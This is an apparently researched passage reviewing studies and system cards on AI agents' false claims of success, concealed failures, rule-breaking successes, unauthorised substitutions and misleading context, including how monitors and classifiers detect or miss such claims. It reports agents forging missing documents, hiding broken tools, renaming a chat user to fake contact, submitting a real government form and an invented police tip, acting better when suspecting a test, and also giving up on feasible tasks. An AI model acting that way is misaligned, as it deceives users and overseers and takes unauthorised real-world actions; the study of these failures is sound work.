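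A much simpler classifier did better. It represents a run by its words and two-word phrases, giving more weight to those that are rare in other runs, and learns from labelled examples which of them go with false success. On tasks that were not in its training data, it scored 0.825 or 0.849, depending on the learning method. A small neural network that Advani trained for the same purpose scored 0.827. The classifier takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

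This result is partly circular. Every false success in the data contains one of the phrases that define the label, while a real success can end in any wording, so a classifier could score well partly by learning the list of phrases. Advani removed the 30 most informative words and phrases, and the score fell only from 0.940 to 0.939. Training on everything except the closing message still gave 0.924. These checks are only partly reassuring, because the 0.940 and 0.939 come from an easier test in which the same tasks appear in the training and test data, and the 0.924 apparently does too. In such a test, a classifier can do well by recognising tasks that agents often fail.

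The classifier also depends on the vocabulary of its setting. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, it scored below 0.70. One version scored 0.83 with 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, so a company would have to label some of its own runs before using the classifier.

In another test, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures so that they claimed success. This turned the runs into false successes, but the classifier relabeled only 10 of them that way. An agent that claims success in an unfamiliar way might evade detection as easily.

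For AppWorld, Advani reports an AUROC of 0.95 for a classifier that reads the sequence of tool calls and at most 0.54 for the judges. Every run in the comparison had failed, so these figures do not show that the classifier can detect false success. It learned to tell agents that wrote "success" from agents that wrote "fail", which a monitor could do by reading the status. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, and the right answer was always no. A perfect judge would have rated both groups as equally suspicious and scored about 0.5. A useful test would have compared the 1,425 false claims of success with the 589 true ones from the same agent designs.

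The evidence against AI judges therefore comes from tau2-bench and from models released in 2024 and 2025. Newer judges, which Advani did not test, may do better.

### Does the classifier catch four to eight times as many?

Advani claims that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human checking. If people check the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier reportedly catches 72% of the false successes and the judge 13%.

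The published figures show that these percentages come from different sets of runs. The classifier flagged 10% of runs. Half of those were false successes, and they made up 72% of the false successes in its test set. False successes must therefore have been 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or about 7%, of that set, which matches the full tau2-bench data once the honest and ambiguous failures are removed. The judge also flagged 10% of runs. Of its flags, 58% were correct, and they caught 13% of the false successes, so the same calculation gives 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or about 45%. This fits the set that Advani built for the judges, which has roughly 95 false successes and 105 real ones.

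The judge could not have matched the classifier on such a set. Ten percent of 200 runs is 20, so even a perfect judge would have caught at most 20 of the 95 false successes, or 21%. On the classifier's set, a perfect detector would have caught every false success.

The mismatch makes little difference for this judge, however, because the judge is close to guessing. Such a detector flags about the same share of false successes as of all runs, however common false successes are. Recalculating the judge's hits and false alarms for a set with 7% false successes gives a catch rate of about 15% instead of 13%.

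The classifier's figure is the less reliable of the two. Its published catch rates at three levels of checking imply an AUROC of about 0.91 or slightly higher. It scored only 0.83 on new tasks, so the catch rates probably come from the easier test. If the AUROC is 0.83 and scores follow bell curves, as is usually assumed, the classifier would catch around 46% of false successes when people check 10% of runs. The same method gives about 21% for the best judge. On new tasks, the classifier therefore probably catches two or three times as many false successes as the best judge, rather than four to eight times as many.

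The AUROC comparison does not depend on how common false successes are, because it always compares one false success with one real one. On the set built for the judges, the classifier scored 0.834 and the best judge 0.640. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms at the 10% level, and Advani recommends it only for choosing which runs a person should check.

### When the task cannot be done

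In tau2-bench, an agent may fail because the task is hard. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead gives agents tasks they cannot properly complete and checks whether they admit it. Its 200 tasks, 40 of each of five types, cover fields such as medicine, law and economics. In some, a tool is broken or missing. In others, the file does not contain the answer, or the document the agent has to download does not exist.

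Guo and colleagues borrow the term "upward deception" from research on employees who hide problems from their superiors. They define it as a final report that looks like a success when the trace shows a failure, whether or not the agent intended to deceive. It also covers agents that answer without mentioning that they never opened the relevant file, so it is broader than false success, which requires a claim that the task is complete.

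They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows how often the models did this, with the lowest and highest rates.

| Situation and behaviour | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot open the file, answers without saying so | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
| File lacks the information, answers anyway | 76.4% | 55.0% (Llama 3.1) | 90.0% (Kimi K2) |
| Cannot open the file, silently uses one with a similar name | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1) | 90.0% (GLM-4.5) |
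| Has no download tool, does not report the failed download | 72.1% | 30.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (Llama 3.1, DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus) |
| Has no download tool, forges the document | 22.3% | 5.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5) | 42.5% (Kimi K2) |
| Document does not exist, agent does not report this | 60.7% | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus) |
| Document does not exist, agent forges it | 45.0% | 0% (GPT-5) | 70.0% (DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus) |

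The forged documents are the most worrying result. An agent that could not download a policy report wrote one itself, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as if it were real, so a user who opened the folder would find the file there. Guo and colleagues counted a run as honest if either the message or the file hinted that the content was synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote such files too, but it labelled them, which is why its forgery rates are so low.

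OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to be less deceptive, which Guo and colleagues think explains its good results when a document did not exist. But GPT-5 still answered without mentioning the problem in 62.5% of the tasks with a broken reading tool, and it left the failed download unreported in 72.5% of the tasks without a download tool.

With 40 tasks in each cell, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so small differences between models could easily be due to chance. The high averages are harder to explain that way. However, the researchers had blocked the proper way of doing every task, so a user whose tools usually work would see this behaviour far less often.

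GPT-5 was both the judge in this study and one of the models tested. Its question as judge was easier than the one in Advani's study. The researchers already knew that the task had failed, so GPT-5 mostly had to check whether the agent's message mentioned the problem. Advani's results therefore cast less doubt on GPT-5's judgments here than they might seem to.

Many of the file-reading tasks required an answer in a set format, such as one option from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement, the share of runs in which the agent hid the failure fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. A multiple-choice question gives an agent no obvious place to report that it could not open the file. Developers often require fixed formats so that other software can read the output, and this may make failures harder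 to see.

Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but the three models still hid 25% to 50% of failures. In a further test, Guo, Liu and colleagues (ICML 2026) gave agents a tool for reporting failure. The concealment rate fell from 92.5% to 25% when the reading tool was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing.

### Successes that break the rules

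A run can also reach the right result in the wrong way. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this corrupt success. For example, an agent may cancel the right booking but tell the customer about a rule that does not exist, or skip a check that company policy requires. A benchmark that checks only the database gives the run full marks.

Cao and colleagues ran three models on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. GPT-5 then read each transcript alongside the company's policy and the correct solution. It checked whether the agent followed policy, described policy correctly, reported data correctly, did what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. A successful run counted as corrupt if it failed any of these checks.

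Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt. GPT-5 had the lowest share, in retail, where its success rate fell from 79% to 58% when corrupt successes were excluded. Mistral Large 3 had the highest, in the airline tasks, where its rate fell from 40% to 9%. Excluding corrupt successes also changed the ranking in retail, where Mistral Large 3 went from leading Kimi K2 Thinking by 68% to 61% to trailing it by 16% to 27%.

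These figures are sometimes much higher than the rates of false success, but most of the violations were not false claims about the agent's own actions. Cao and colleagues manually examined all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks. Mismatches between what the agent said it did and what it did made up 18.9% of GPT-5's errors, 14.7% of Mistral's and 2.2% of Kimi's. Breaking or misstating policy was more common for all three models. In many of GPT-5's mismatches, the agent said it would make a change the customer had confirmed, then made no tool call.

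The manual review confirmed about 94–95% of the corrupt successes that the judge identified. It did not look for violations that the judge missed, so it is better evidence that the identified cases are real than that the count is complete. The judge's good performance is consistent with Advani's findings because the judges had different tasks. Cao and colleagues gave their judge the policy and the solution and asked about specific violations, whereas Advani's judges had to give one verdict on the whole run.

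Some corrupt successes are more serious than others, depending on the violation. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all corrupt successes alike, so a run with one badly worded statement about fares counts the same as a run with a forbidden refund.

Their review also found faults in the benchmark. Some tasks leave out a legitimate way of solving the customer's problem, so the program that compares databases fails an agent that uses it. If the agent truthfully reports that it solved the problem, its report would look like a false success. Advani used the later version of the benchmark. If that version still has some of these faults, a few of the 616 false successes may be correct reports that were scored wrongly.

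### What developers report about newer models

The academic studies mostly cover models from 2025 or earlier. For newer models, the main sources are system cards, in which developers describe their safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests of false reporting. One uses coding tasks that OpenAI selected because they tend to produce dishonest reports, such as false claims to have finished an action, checked a result or left work running in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In an updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol did so nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI added to the card later in September.

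In the other test, the model gets a task that normally requires a web search, but the search tool does not work. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in its final message in 77.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 1.6%. The setup resembles the broken tools in the study by Guo and colleagues, and the result suggests that developers can greatly reduce this kind of concealment. The size of the improvement is less certain. OpenAI originally reported a tenfold difference in the system card, then slightly updated the test and added an appendix on 29 September with the percentages above, which differ by a factor of almost fifty.

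Neither test measures how often users get false reports. OpenAI chose coding tasks that are difficult for a model to report on accurately, and it left out the standard instructions that its products include to prevent false reports.

A third set of figures comes from tasks closer to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol write a new ending. Another model simulated the tools' responses, and a monitor rated the endings for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) highlights that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the counts were small (34 and 73). The published examples also concern agents that used credentials or changed safeguards without permission, not false reports.

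According to the system card, overclaiming success usually counts as low severity. Flags at the two lowest severity levels fell 30%, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. Those levels also include other behaviour, such as ignoring instructions, so false claims of success account for only part of the 13.62%. Low-severity problems are much more frequent than the serious ones in the headline.

The drop may overstate the improvement for two reasons. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a model may behave better when it suspects a test. Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded such runs, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. The monitor also relied on the models' written reasoning, where the same system card reports that Astra is less likely to reveal misbehaviour, so some of the drop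 may reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. This related weakness is not a false claim to have finished a task, but it could mislead a user in much the same way, because the confidence of the message does not reflect the evidence the model has.

### What users' reports can add

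Benchmarks and simulations cannot show which false reports cause trouble in practice. *Scheming in the wild*, by the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, collects nearly 700 incidents that users had reported publicly. These incidents include several kinds of misbehaviour, so not all of them are false reports of success.

It also cannot give a rate, because nobody knows how many runs went without incident. People are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a file that an agent falsely claimed to have updated. Popular products will generate more posts than obscure ones, even if their agents make false claims no more often. Reports could rise over time because agents have become less reliable, because more people use them, or because the press has taken an interest. *Babysitting AI Agents* has the same limitation, since its percentages are shares of complaints,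 not of runs.

Collections of user reports also miss the false claims of success that users never discovered. But most users who post reports cannot show a full trace, and some will have misunderstood what the agent did or said. These errors push the count in opposite directions, and the reports alone are not enough to tell which is larger.

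## Substituting something else for what was asked

Over-helpfulness substitution occurs when an agent cannot find or obtain what the user asked for and uses a plausible alternative without authorisation. An agent that reports a missing file has not substituted anything, and a shopping agent that buys another brand of coffee has permission if the customer ticked "allow substitutions". Altering something the agent already had is a different fault, an unrequested edit. For example, DeepSeek V3.1 failed three of Roig's 30 runs of the shorter line-copying task because it left out the full stop at the end of each line, although the tool had returned the lines complete.

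The alternative has to be plausible for people to miss it. They notice an empty cell or an error message more readily than a sensible-looking figure for the wrong company.

Substitution can overlap with hallucinated compliance. If an agent reports a figure for a company with a similar name and tells the user so, it has substituted one company for another but has said nothing false. If it presents the figure as belonging to the company the user named, it has also falsely claimed to have done what was asked.

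### A company that is not in the database

The clearest cases come from the six-question database task (Q502 in KAMI) in Roig's study. The company names are random, so some questions are about a company that has no records. A small invented database shows what can happen in that case.

| Company | Orders |
|---|---|
| Harrow Foods | 12 |
| Mason Steel | 21 |
| Tern Logistics | 7 |

Suppose the question is how many orders came from Harlow Foods. A careful agent would work like this:

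1. It queries the orders for the exact name "Harlow Foods" and gets 0.
2. It lists all the company names, in case the database has the company under a slightly different one, and finds no Harlow Foods.
3. It writes 0 to the answer file.

In one of DeepSeek's two failure patterns on this task, the agent also found that the company was missing but carried on. Sometimes it chose a company with a similar name, which would give 12 in the invented database. At other times it treated the missing company as "all companies" and dropped the condition from the query, which would give 40. Each number is correct for the substituted query but doesn't answer the original question.

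Step 2 is necessary because a 0 can also be wrong. In DeepSeek's other failure pattern, the agent looked up the valid status codes after a query returned 0, but did not look up the location codes when they caused the same problem. Granite 4 Small filtered by the region code "SW" without checking which codes the database used, got 0 and accepted it. An agent therefore has to investigate a 0, then accept it if the investigation confirms it. Replacing a guessed region code with the database's code for the same region is a correction, whereas replacing Harlow Foods with Harrow Foods changes what the question is about.

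DeepSeek failed 16 of the 30 runs that Roig read, but Roig does not report how many of those failures were substitutions. Maverick also substituted similar companies, though its most common mistake was guessing the values to filter by. Roig mentions no substituted companies in the notes on Granite for this task, but this is weak evidence that Granite is less prone to substitution, because it went wrong in so many other ways.

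The right answer may not be 0, because the unhinted version of the task apparently gave no rule for missing companies. A count or sum over no orders is 0, but an average is undefined. A bare 0 also doesn't show whether a company placed no orders or is missing from the database, which many users would want to know. These are fair criticisms of an answer file that has room only for a number, but they don't make 12 or 40 a better answer.

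### Disclosed and silent substitutions

According to Roig, DeepSeek often acknowledged the swap in its reasoning. The model was in non-thinking mode, so this reasoning was the ordinary text it wrote between tool calls. Anyone who read the trace would learn that the figure belonged to another company. But the task asked for a JSON file with a number under a given name. If another program loads that file into a sales report, the report will show 12 orders for Harlow Foods, and the acknowledgment will remain in a log that people may not read.

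Disclosing a substitution is useful only if the disclosure reaches the person or program that relies on the result. A note in the agent's final message is enough for someone who reads it before using the file, but a program that reads only the file will miss the disclosure unless the developer has provided a field for it and the program checks that field. Guo and colleagues found that agents hid failures less often when the researchers dropped the requirement for a fixed answer format, and agents would probably hide substitutions less often too.

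The timing of the disclosure also matters. An agent that writes "There is no Harlow Foods. Do you mean Harrow Foods?" before acting leaves the decision to the user. If it reports the substitution only afterwards, the user can discard a wrong figure but may not be able to take back a payment or an email.

In a silent substitution, the agent doesn't disclose the change in either its message or its result. Some agents in the study by Guo and colleagues did this when they used a file with a similar name.

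### What a hint changed

KAMI includes an easier version of the database task, Q602, with a two-sentence hint to begin by examining the schema and to "assume the answer is 0" for any question about a company that is not in the database. Roig compares DeepSeek's results on the two versions.

| Version | Successes out of 30 in each of eight passes | Total out of 240 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
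| Q502, without the hint | 14, 16, 20, 15, 18, 12, 19, 13 | 127 | 52.92% |
| Q602, with the hint | 27, 25, 28, 28, 25, 28, 23, 26 | 210 | 87.50% |

Failures fell from 113 to 30 with the hint. The drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, since the worst pass with the hint was better than the best pass without it.

It is less clear which sentence of the hint caused the improvement. Roig reports that the hint almost completely removed confusion over missing companies and also ended guessing about the schema. The schema instruction can have a large effect by itself. On the one-question database task, Granite succeeded in 13 of 30 runs without it and in all 30 with it. DeepSeek succeeded in all 30 runs of that task without any hint, so most of its improvement probably came from the sentence about missing companies, but only testing each sentence separately could confirm that.

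The hint also supplied the exact rule that the agent had lacked. The experiment therefore shows that DeepSeek can follow a rule about missing companies, but not that it became better at recognising on its own when to leave a gap unfilled. Most of the remaining failures involved missing status data, which the hint did not mention. Developers can expect such a hint to work well for the gaps it names, but they can't count on it for others.

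### Other things that agents replace

An agent can drop a condition from a question even when the data for it exists. In the one-question database task, Granite sometimes found the right table but not the name of the region column, and then counted the orders from every region. This still counts as substitution, because Granite failed to get what it needed and answered a broader question instead. But it had no need to report that the task was impossible, because a call to the schema tool would have given it the column name.

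Agents can make a similar error when nothing is missing. In the task with six questions and four CSV files, DeepSeek took "East" to mean the Northeast and Southeast together, and Maverick read "South" just as broadly in a related task. Roig explains that the regions in these files do not overlap, so the agents should have matched the names exactly. An agent that combines two regions to answer a question about "East" has misread the question if the file has a region with that name, and has substituted for a missing region if it does not. The output is the same in both cases, so the reader has to check the data to tell which error occurred.

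Some agents invent the missing values. Maverick's "hypothetical" 100 customers are the best example, because few people would question an ordinary-looking average age of 35.5. In another run, the agent had to copy seven lines from a text but instead filled the answer file with placeholders such as "Line 5 content" and "Line 17 content", which anyone who opened the file would notice at once.

Granite made a more deceptive substitution in the task with four CSV files. It usually began by trying to open the files with its database tools, which cannot read them. In some runs it never recovered, and instead created its own database tables, put a couple of made-up rows into them and answered the questions from those rows. The trace of such a run contains genuine queries and tool results, so a reviewer who checked that every figure came from a tool, but not where the rows came from, would find nothing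 wrong.

Agents may also replace the method. KAMI scores only the outcome, so an agent may harmlessly create directories with a Python script instead of the directory tool. Replacing the method does harm when the new one cannot do the job. In the CSV tasks, Granite often read the files and estimated the totals from the text instead of calculating them, and in one case it gave 305,460 when the right answer was 920,968. Maverick once added twelve orders one after another in its own output and got the correct total, 567,918. A user who received only the answer files could not tell which total was estimated and which was calculated. If an instruction names a tool, such as a company's approved tax calculator, using another one without permission is a substitution even when the results agree, because the user may have had reasons for the choice that the agent does not know.

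An agent can also carry out the requested task in the wrong location. In the Maverick run whose Python script finished without creating its directory, the agent then asked for the current working directory, and the tool returned the directory of the software running the agent. Maverick started building the files and folders there, although the instruction gave the full path to a different location. Roig treats this as context pollution because the tool result misled the agent. It also fits the definition of substitution, because the agent switched to the new location when it could not create the directory at the requested one.

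Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built *TheAgentCompany*, a simulated software company in which agents work with documents and code and write to simulated colleagues. In one task, the agent could not find the person it needed to ask on the company's chat system, so it renamed another user to match. Results from 2024 models do not show how often agents would do this now, but the case shows a kind of substitution that is especially hard to detect. The agent changed the environment, so anyone who later checked whether it had contacted the right person would have found the right name. The forged downloads that Guo and colleagues describe have the same effect, because agents saved them under the requested file name.

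### A real form in place of a practice copy

Most of these examples produced a wrong file in a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) shows that a substitution can also have effects outside a test. One of its four categories of unintended action is the submission of sensitive forms on real websites. In a case described in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, an unreleased research model had a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. Two other accounts, a PhillyVoice article by Drexel University law professor Anat Lior and *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* in the Japanese trade publication ITmedia, mention only the failure to load.

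The case meets all three conditions. The practice copy was unavailable, the real form was an obvious alternative, and nobody had authorised the model to use it. It is more serious than a wrong company in a sales report because a practice copy exists so that mistakes have no consequences, and the real form didn't offer that protection, even if it matched the copy in every other respect.

Anthropic judges that the cases it has found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the security incidents it had disclosed in July and September. Its judgment is difficult for outsiders to check because it does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request. A White House statement quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* uses stronger language, referring to "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and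 other systems". The statement covers several incidents together, so it does not show how officials regard the form in particular.

Two other incidents in the same category help mark the limits of the definition. In one, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to fill in forms but stop before the final submission. According to Search Engine Journal, the model submitted several of them by mistake because it expected another confirmation page. The model was wrong about what the button would do, but nothing it needed was missing and it did not choose an alternative.

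In the other incident, the same model had to invent sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model made up a sighting and submitted it. The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached detectives. This is not a clear case of substitution either, because the instructions asked for invented tasks, but it bears on what counts as authorisation. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not mention submitting forms in general. Lior argues in PhillyVoice that the model treated anything not on the list of prohibitions as acceptable, and that developers should tell agents what they may do as well as what they may not.

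A reasonable rule is that an agent may fill in a detail if the user would clearly accept any sensible choice, but needs permission if the choice changes what the user gets or what happens to other people. For example, the agent may decide how to lay out a table but not which company the table is about. The agent should not treat a substitute as authorised just because nobody has prohibited it, since no user could list every company, file or form that an agent might use in place of the right one. Limiting the agent to what the instruction spells out would also be unworkable, because every instruction leaves out details and an agent that asked about each of them would be of little use.

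Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, in which the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Roig similarly attributes substituted companies to developers training models to be helpful. Both accounts suggest that substitution comes from the same tendency that makes agents useful. DeepSeek's successful runs also owe much to persistence. When its code failed or a query returned something odd, it usually looked for the cause and tried again.

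### How often agents stop when they should

KAMI and the Anthropic report do not give a rate for substitution. The benchmark *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader measurement by testing whether agents recognise when not to act. In this benchmark, an agent abstains by ending the run with an explicit refusal or a request for clarification.

The benchmark consists of 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version is fine to carry out, and the other differs in a single detail of the instruction, environment or tools that makes it wrong to go ahead. Some problems are visible before the agent acts, such as a missing parameter, an ambiguous or contradictory instruction, very high stakes, or the lack of a tool that the task needs. Others appear only during the run, when a tool fails, two sources disagree or a new risk arises. The benchmark covers more than substitution,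 but many of its tasks create the conditions for it.

In one task, the user asks for a briefing based on a presentation that should be the approved 2024 draft of a privacy law. The agent is told to check this against the file's metadata and a registry of reports. The metadata lists the version as 2024, but the registry lists it as 2025. An agent that writes the briefing anyway substitutes a draft of uncertain status for the approved one, when it should have stopped to ask.

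Liu and colleagues score the agent's actions as well as its words. If a task involves changing something, such as deleting a file or sending an email, the agent passes the version that calls for abstention only if the trace doesn't contain the critical action and another model, GPT-5.4, judges that the final reply abstains. An agent that takes the critical action and adds a few words of doubt fails, as does one that stops partway without an explanation. If the task only asks for information, GPT-5.4's judgment of the reply determines whether the agent passes.

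The main measure, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets only one version of each pair right, so it scores 0%. An agent that ignores the content and acts at random with probability *p* passes a pair with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. An agent therefore has to tell the two versions apart to score well.

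The best of 17 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 of the models scored below 50%. The group included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. An agent can lose a pair by wrongly going ahead, but also by refusing the feasible version or failing to carry it out, so the best agent did not necessarily go ahead wrongly in all of the 40.5% of pairs it lost. Liu and colleagues report a separate abstention rate that counts only the pairs in which the agent completed the feasible version.

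They also found that an agent's ability to abstain was only weakly related to its ability to solve tasks, and concluded that making models better at tasks will not be enough to make them abstain when they should. Seventeen models is a small sample for that claim, but it is consistent with Roig's study, where DeepSeek was by far the strongest of the three models and still substituted companies.

Some agents abstained too late. Liu and colleagues give the example of a traveller who wants to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancels the flight, finds no suitable seat and honestly reports that the rebooking failed, but the traveller now has no flight. An agent that checked for a seat before cancelling could have reported the same thing without doing harm.

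The scores are somewhat uncertain. Each model attempted each task once, and with 263 pairs the margin of error is about six percentage points. The judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the models tested. Language models wrote the tasks and built the environments. Three people each reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and rated between 94 and 98 of them as well designed, so a few percent of the pairs may be faulty. That is too few to explain why most models failed more than half of the pairs.

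The opposite error is giving up on a feasible task, which Granite did in Roig's six-table task. In 4 of its 11 failed runs, the agent retrieved the schema, concluded that a necessary table was missing and gave up, although the schema contained everything it needed. One of these runs was the honest failure with an empty value in the answer file. A false 0 or an invented total would have been worse, but the user still didn't get an answer that was available. Measures that make agents more willing to stop may cause more of these failures, and a benchmark needs feasible tasks to detect them.

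### Adapting, asking, returning zero and stopping

The definition is easy to apply when an agent makes up a customer count, but harder when a user misspells a name. If a user asks about "Microsfot" and the database contains one company called Microsoft, the company the user asked about is not missing. The agent should correct the name, carry on and mention the correction. Harlow Foods and Harrow Foods differ by only one letter, but both are plausible company names, so the agent cannot tell from the spelling alone whether the user made a mistake. It would need other evidence, such as a customer number or an earlier message that mentions the right name.

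Without such evidence, the best response depends on the task. If the user wants to know how many orders Harlow Foods placed, the agent can return 0, explain that the company is not in the database, and add that Harrow Foods has 12 orders. This would be more useful to someone who had misremembered the name than the bare 0 that KAMI rewards. DeepSeek's mistake was giving the similar company's figure in place of the requested one, rather than noticing that company at all. If the user wants to pay Harlow Foods, the agent should ask before sending any money.

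An agent should return 0 only for a count or a sum, and only after checking that there is nothing to count or add. If it could not open the orders table, the number of orders is unknown, and returning 0 would be inventing a value.

When an item is out of stock, what the agent should do depends largely on what the customer has already agreed to. Online grocers often let customers choose in advance whether to accept replacements. A customer who has accepted them has authorised a different brand of oat milk, but probably not almond milk, and certainly not if the order mentions a nut allergy. If the customer hasn't agreed to replacements but is available, the agent should ask. If the customer is unavailable, it is usually safer to leave the item out and say so, because the customer can still buy it later.

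Some instructions cannot be followed to the letter. KAMI's task with a single CSV file asks for the average age of the customers without rounding, in full floating-point precision, meaning all the digits the computer normally keeps. If 75 customers have ages that add up to 3,253, the average is 43.37333..., and the threes repeat forever, so no file can hold the unrounded number. Because the instruction specifies floating-point precision, an agent that writes down as many digits as the computer keeps has done what the user meant. In one run, Maverick calculated the correct average, 43.36, but took the ban on rounding too seriously and decided that the answer needed more decimal places. It failed the run because its attempt to add them turned the number into text and caused an error.

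The traveller's request for a window seat cannot be met literally either, but in this case the agent should leave the booking alone, list the available seats and ask. The traveller might be happy with an aisle seat on the next flight or might prefer to keep the original booking. The agent cannot know which, and the cancellation may be irreversible.

Asking only works if somebody is there to answer. Many agents run overnight or as one step in a larger program, where waiting for a reply may hold up every later step. The agent can instead finish the parts of the task that don't depend on the missing item, leave the affected value empty and record the reason where the next program or person will find it. It should not take a step with outside consequences merely because nobody is available to object. When the practice copy of the government form failed to load, the model could have tried loading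 it again and, if that failed, should have stopped, since ending a test without a result does little harm.

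## How irrelevant or false material in the context misleads an agent

Context pollution occurs when irrelevant, outdated or false material in an agent's context makes the agent perform worse than it would have without that material. For example, an agent that has to report this year's sales might add up the wrong figures because last year's spreadsheet is also in its context. A trace records only what happened with the material present, so researchers need a second set of runs without it to establish that it caused the failure.

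Some irrelevant or false material is in the environment before the agent starts, such as a database table that looks relevant but isn't needed (a distractor). The agent adds some itself, because its outputs and tool results stay in the context, where a wrong guess or a failed script can influence each later step. The rest comes from records that the agent's software makes when the agent works for a long time. The software may replace older parts of the context with a summary or save notes for later sessions, and these records can be wrong from the start or go out of date.

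Context pollution is different from running out of context. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) classified 142 failed agent runs and put those that exceeded their turn or token limit in a separate category, "resource exhaustion". An agent can run out of turns with nothing misleading in its context, and a single table can mislead an agent whose context is nearly empty. Both problems can occur in the same run, since reading irrelevant files uses up turns and tokens.

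Distractors also differ from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file in the hope that the agent will follow them. Distractors contain no instructions, and usually nobody put them there to do harm. But an attacker could plant a false fact instead, which might mislead the agent just as an honest mistake in a file would.

### Distractors in the KAMI tasks

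Roig's main evidence for context pollution comes from the database task with six tables (Q503). The agent must find the total revenue from sales of one product category, such as Beauty, to customers in one region. It needs the customers table for the region, the products table for the category and the orders table for the revenue. The other three tables describe companies, employees and suppliers.

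The orders table has an ORDER_AMT column that already contains the revenue from each order, so the correct query adds up this column for the matching orders. But the products table has a BASE_PRICE column, and agents running on all three models sometimes multiplied ORDER_AMT by BASE_PRICE. An invented example with two matching orders shows how much this changes the answer.

| Order | BASE_PRICE | ORDER_AMT | BASE_PRICE × ORDER_AMT |
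|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 24,000 | 3,600,000 |
| 2 | 400 | 31,500 | 12,600,000 |
| Total | | 55,500 | 16,200,000 |

The correct revenue is 55,500, and the agent's query would give 16,200,000. The query runs without an error, so the agent gets no warning from the database.

Two other tasks in Roig's study also have one question each and include material the agent does not need. The table gives successes out of 30 for all three tasks.

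| Task | Not needed for the answer | DeepSeek V3.1 | Llama 4 Maverick | Granite 4 Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q501, database of four tables | 2 tables | 30 | 28 | 13 |
| Q503, database of six tables | 3 tables | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Q403, four CSV files | 3 files | 30 | 21 | 2 |

DeepSeek's ten failures on Q503 all came from multiplying the two columns. Some of Maverick's 11 failures had the same cause. In others, no orders matched and the agent wrote "null" instead of 0. Roig considers this partly the benchmark's fault because the instruction did not specify a format for that case. Four of Granite's 11 failures were the runs in which it wrongly concluded that a table was missing, so at most seven came from the multiplication.

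DeepSeek's drop from 30 to 20 is too large to attribute to chance, but attributing it to the extra tables is harder because the tasks differ in other ways. Q501 asks for a number of orders and requires the agent to combine two tables, while Q503 asks for a sum of money and requires three. Q501 also has a BASE_PRICE column in one of its unneeded tables, but an agent counting orders has no reason to multiply anything by a price.

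The misleading column in Q503, BASE_PRICE, was in the products table, which the agent needed to find the Beauty products. Roig's notes call this table a distractor, but the benchmark's specification marks it as required. Deleting the irrelevant tables (companies, employees and suppliers) would not have removed the column.

The column names may explain the failure better than the number of tables does. Revenue is normally price times units sold, but the orders table in Q503 has no quantity column. An agent looking for the number of units would find only ORDER_AMT, where "AMT" stands for "amount" and could mean either money or units. If so, the agent misread a label as much as it was distracted. It could have avoided the error by looking at a few values, because the column holds sums of money, which run to tens of thousands in the other tasks.

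One of Maverick's runs on the six-question database task (Q502) supports this reading. The agent calculated an average order amount from quantity times base price, although the orders table had a column for the amount. Roig notes that every table in that task was needed for at least one question, so the same confusion can arise without a distractor table. However, it occurred in only one of 17 failed runs there.

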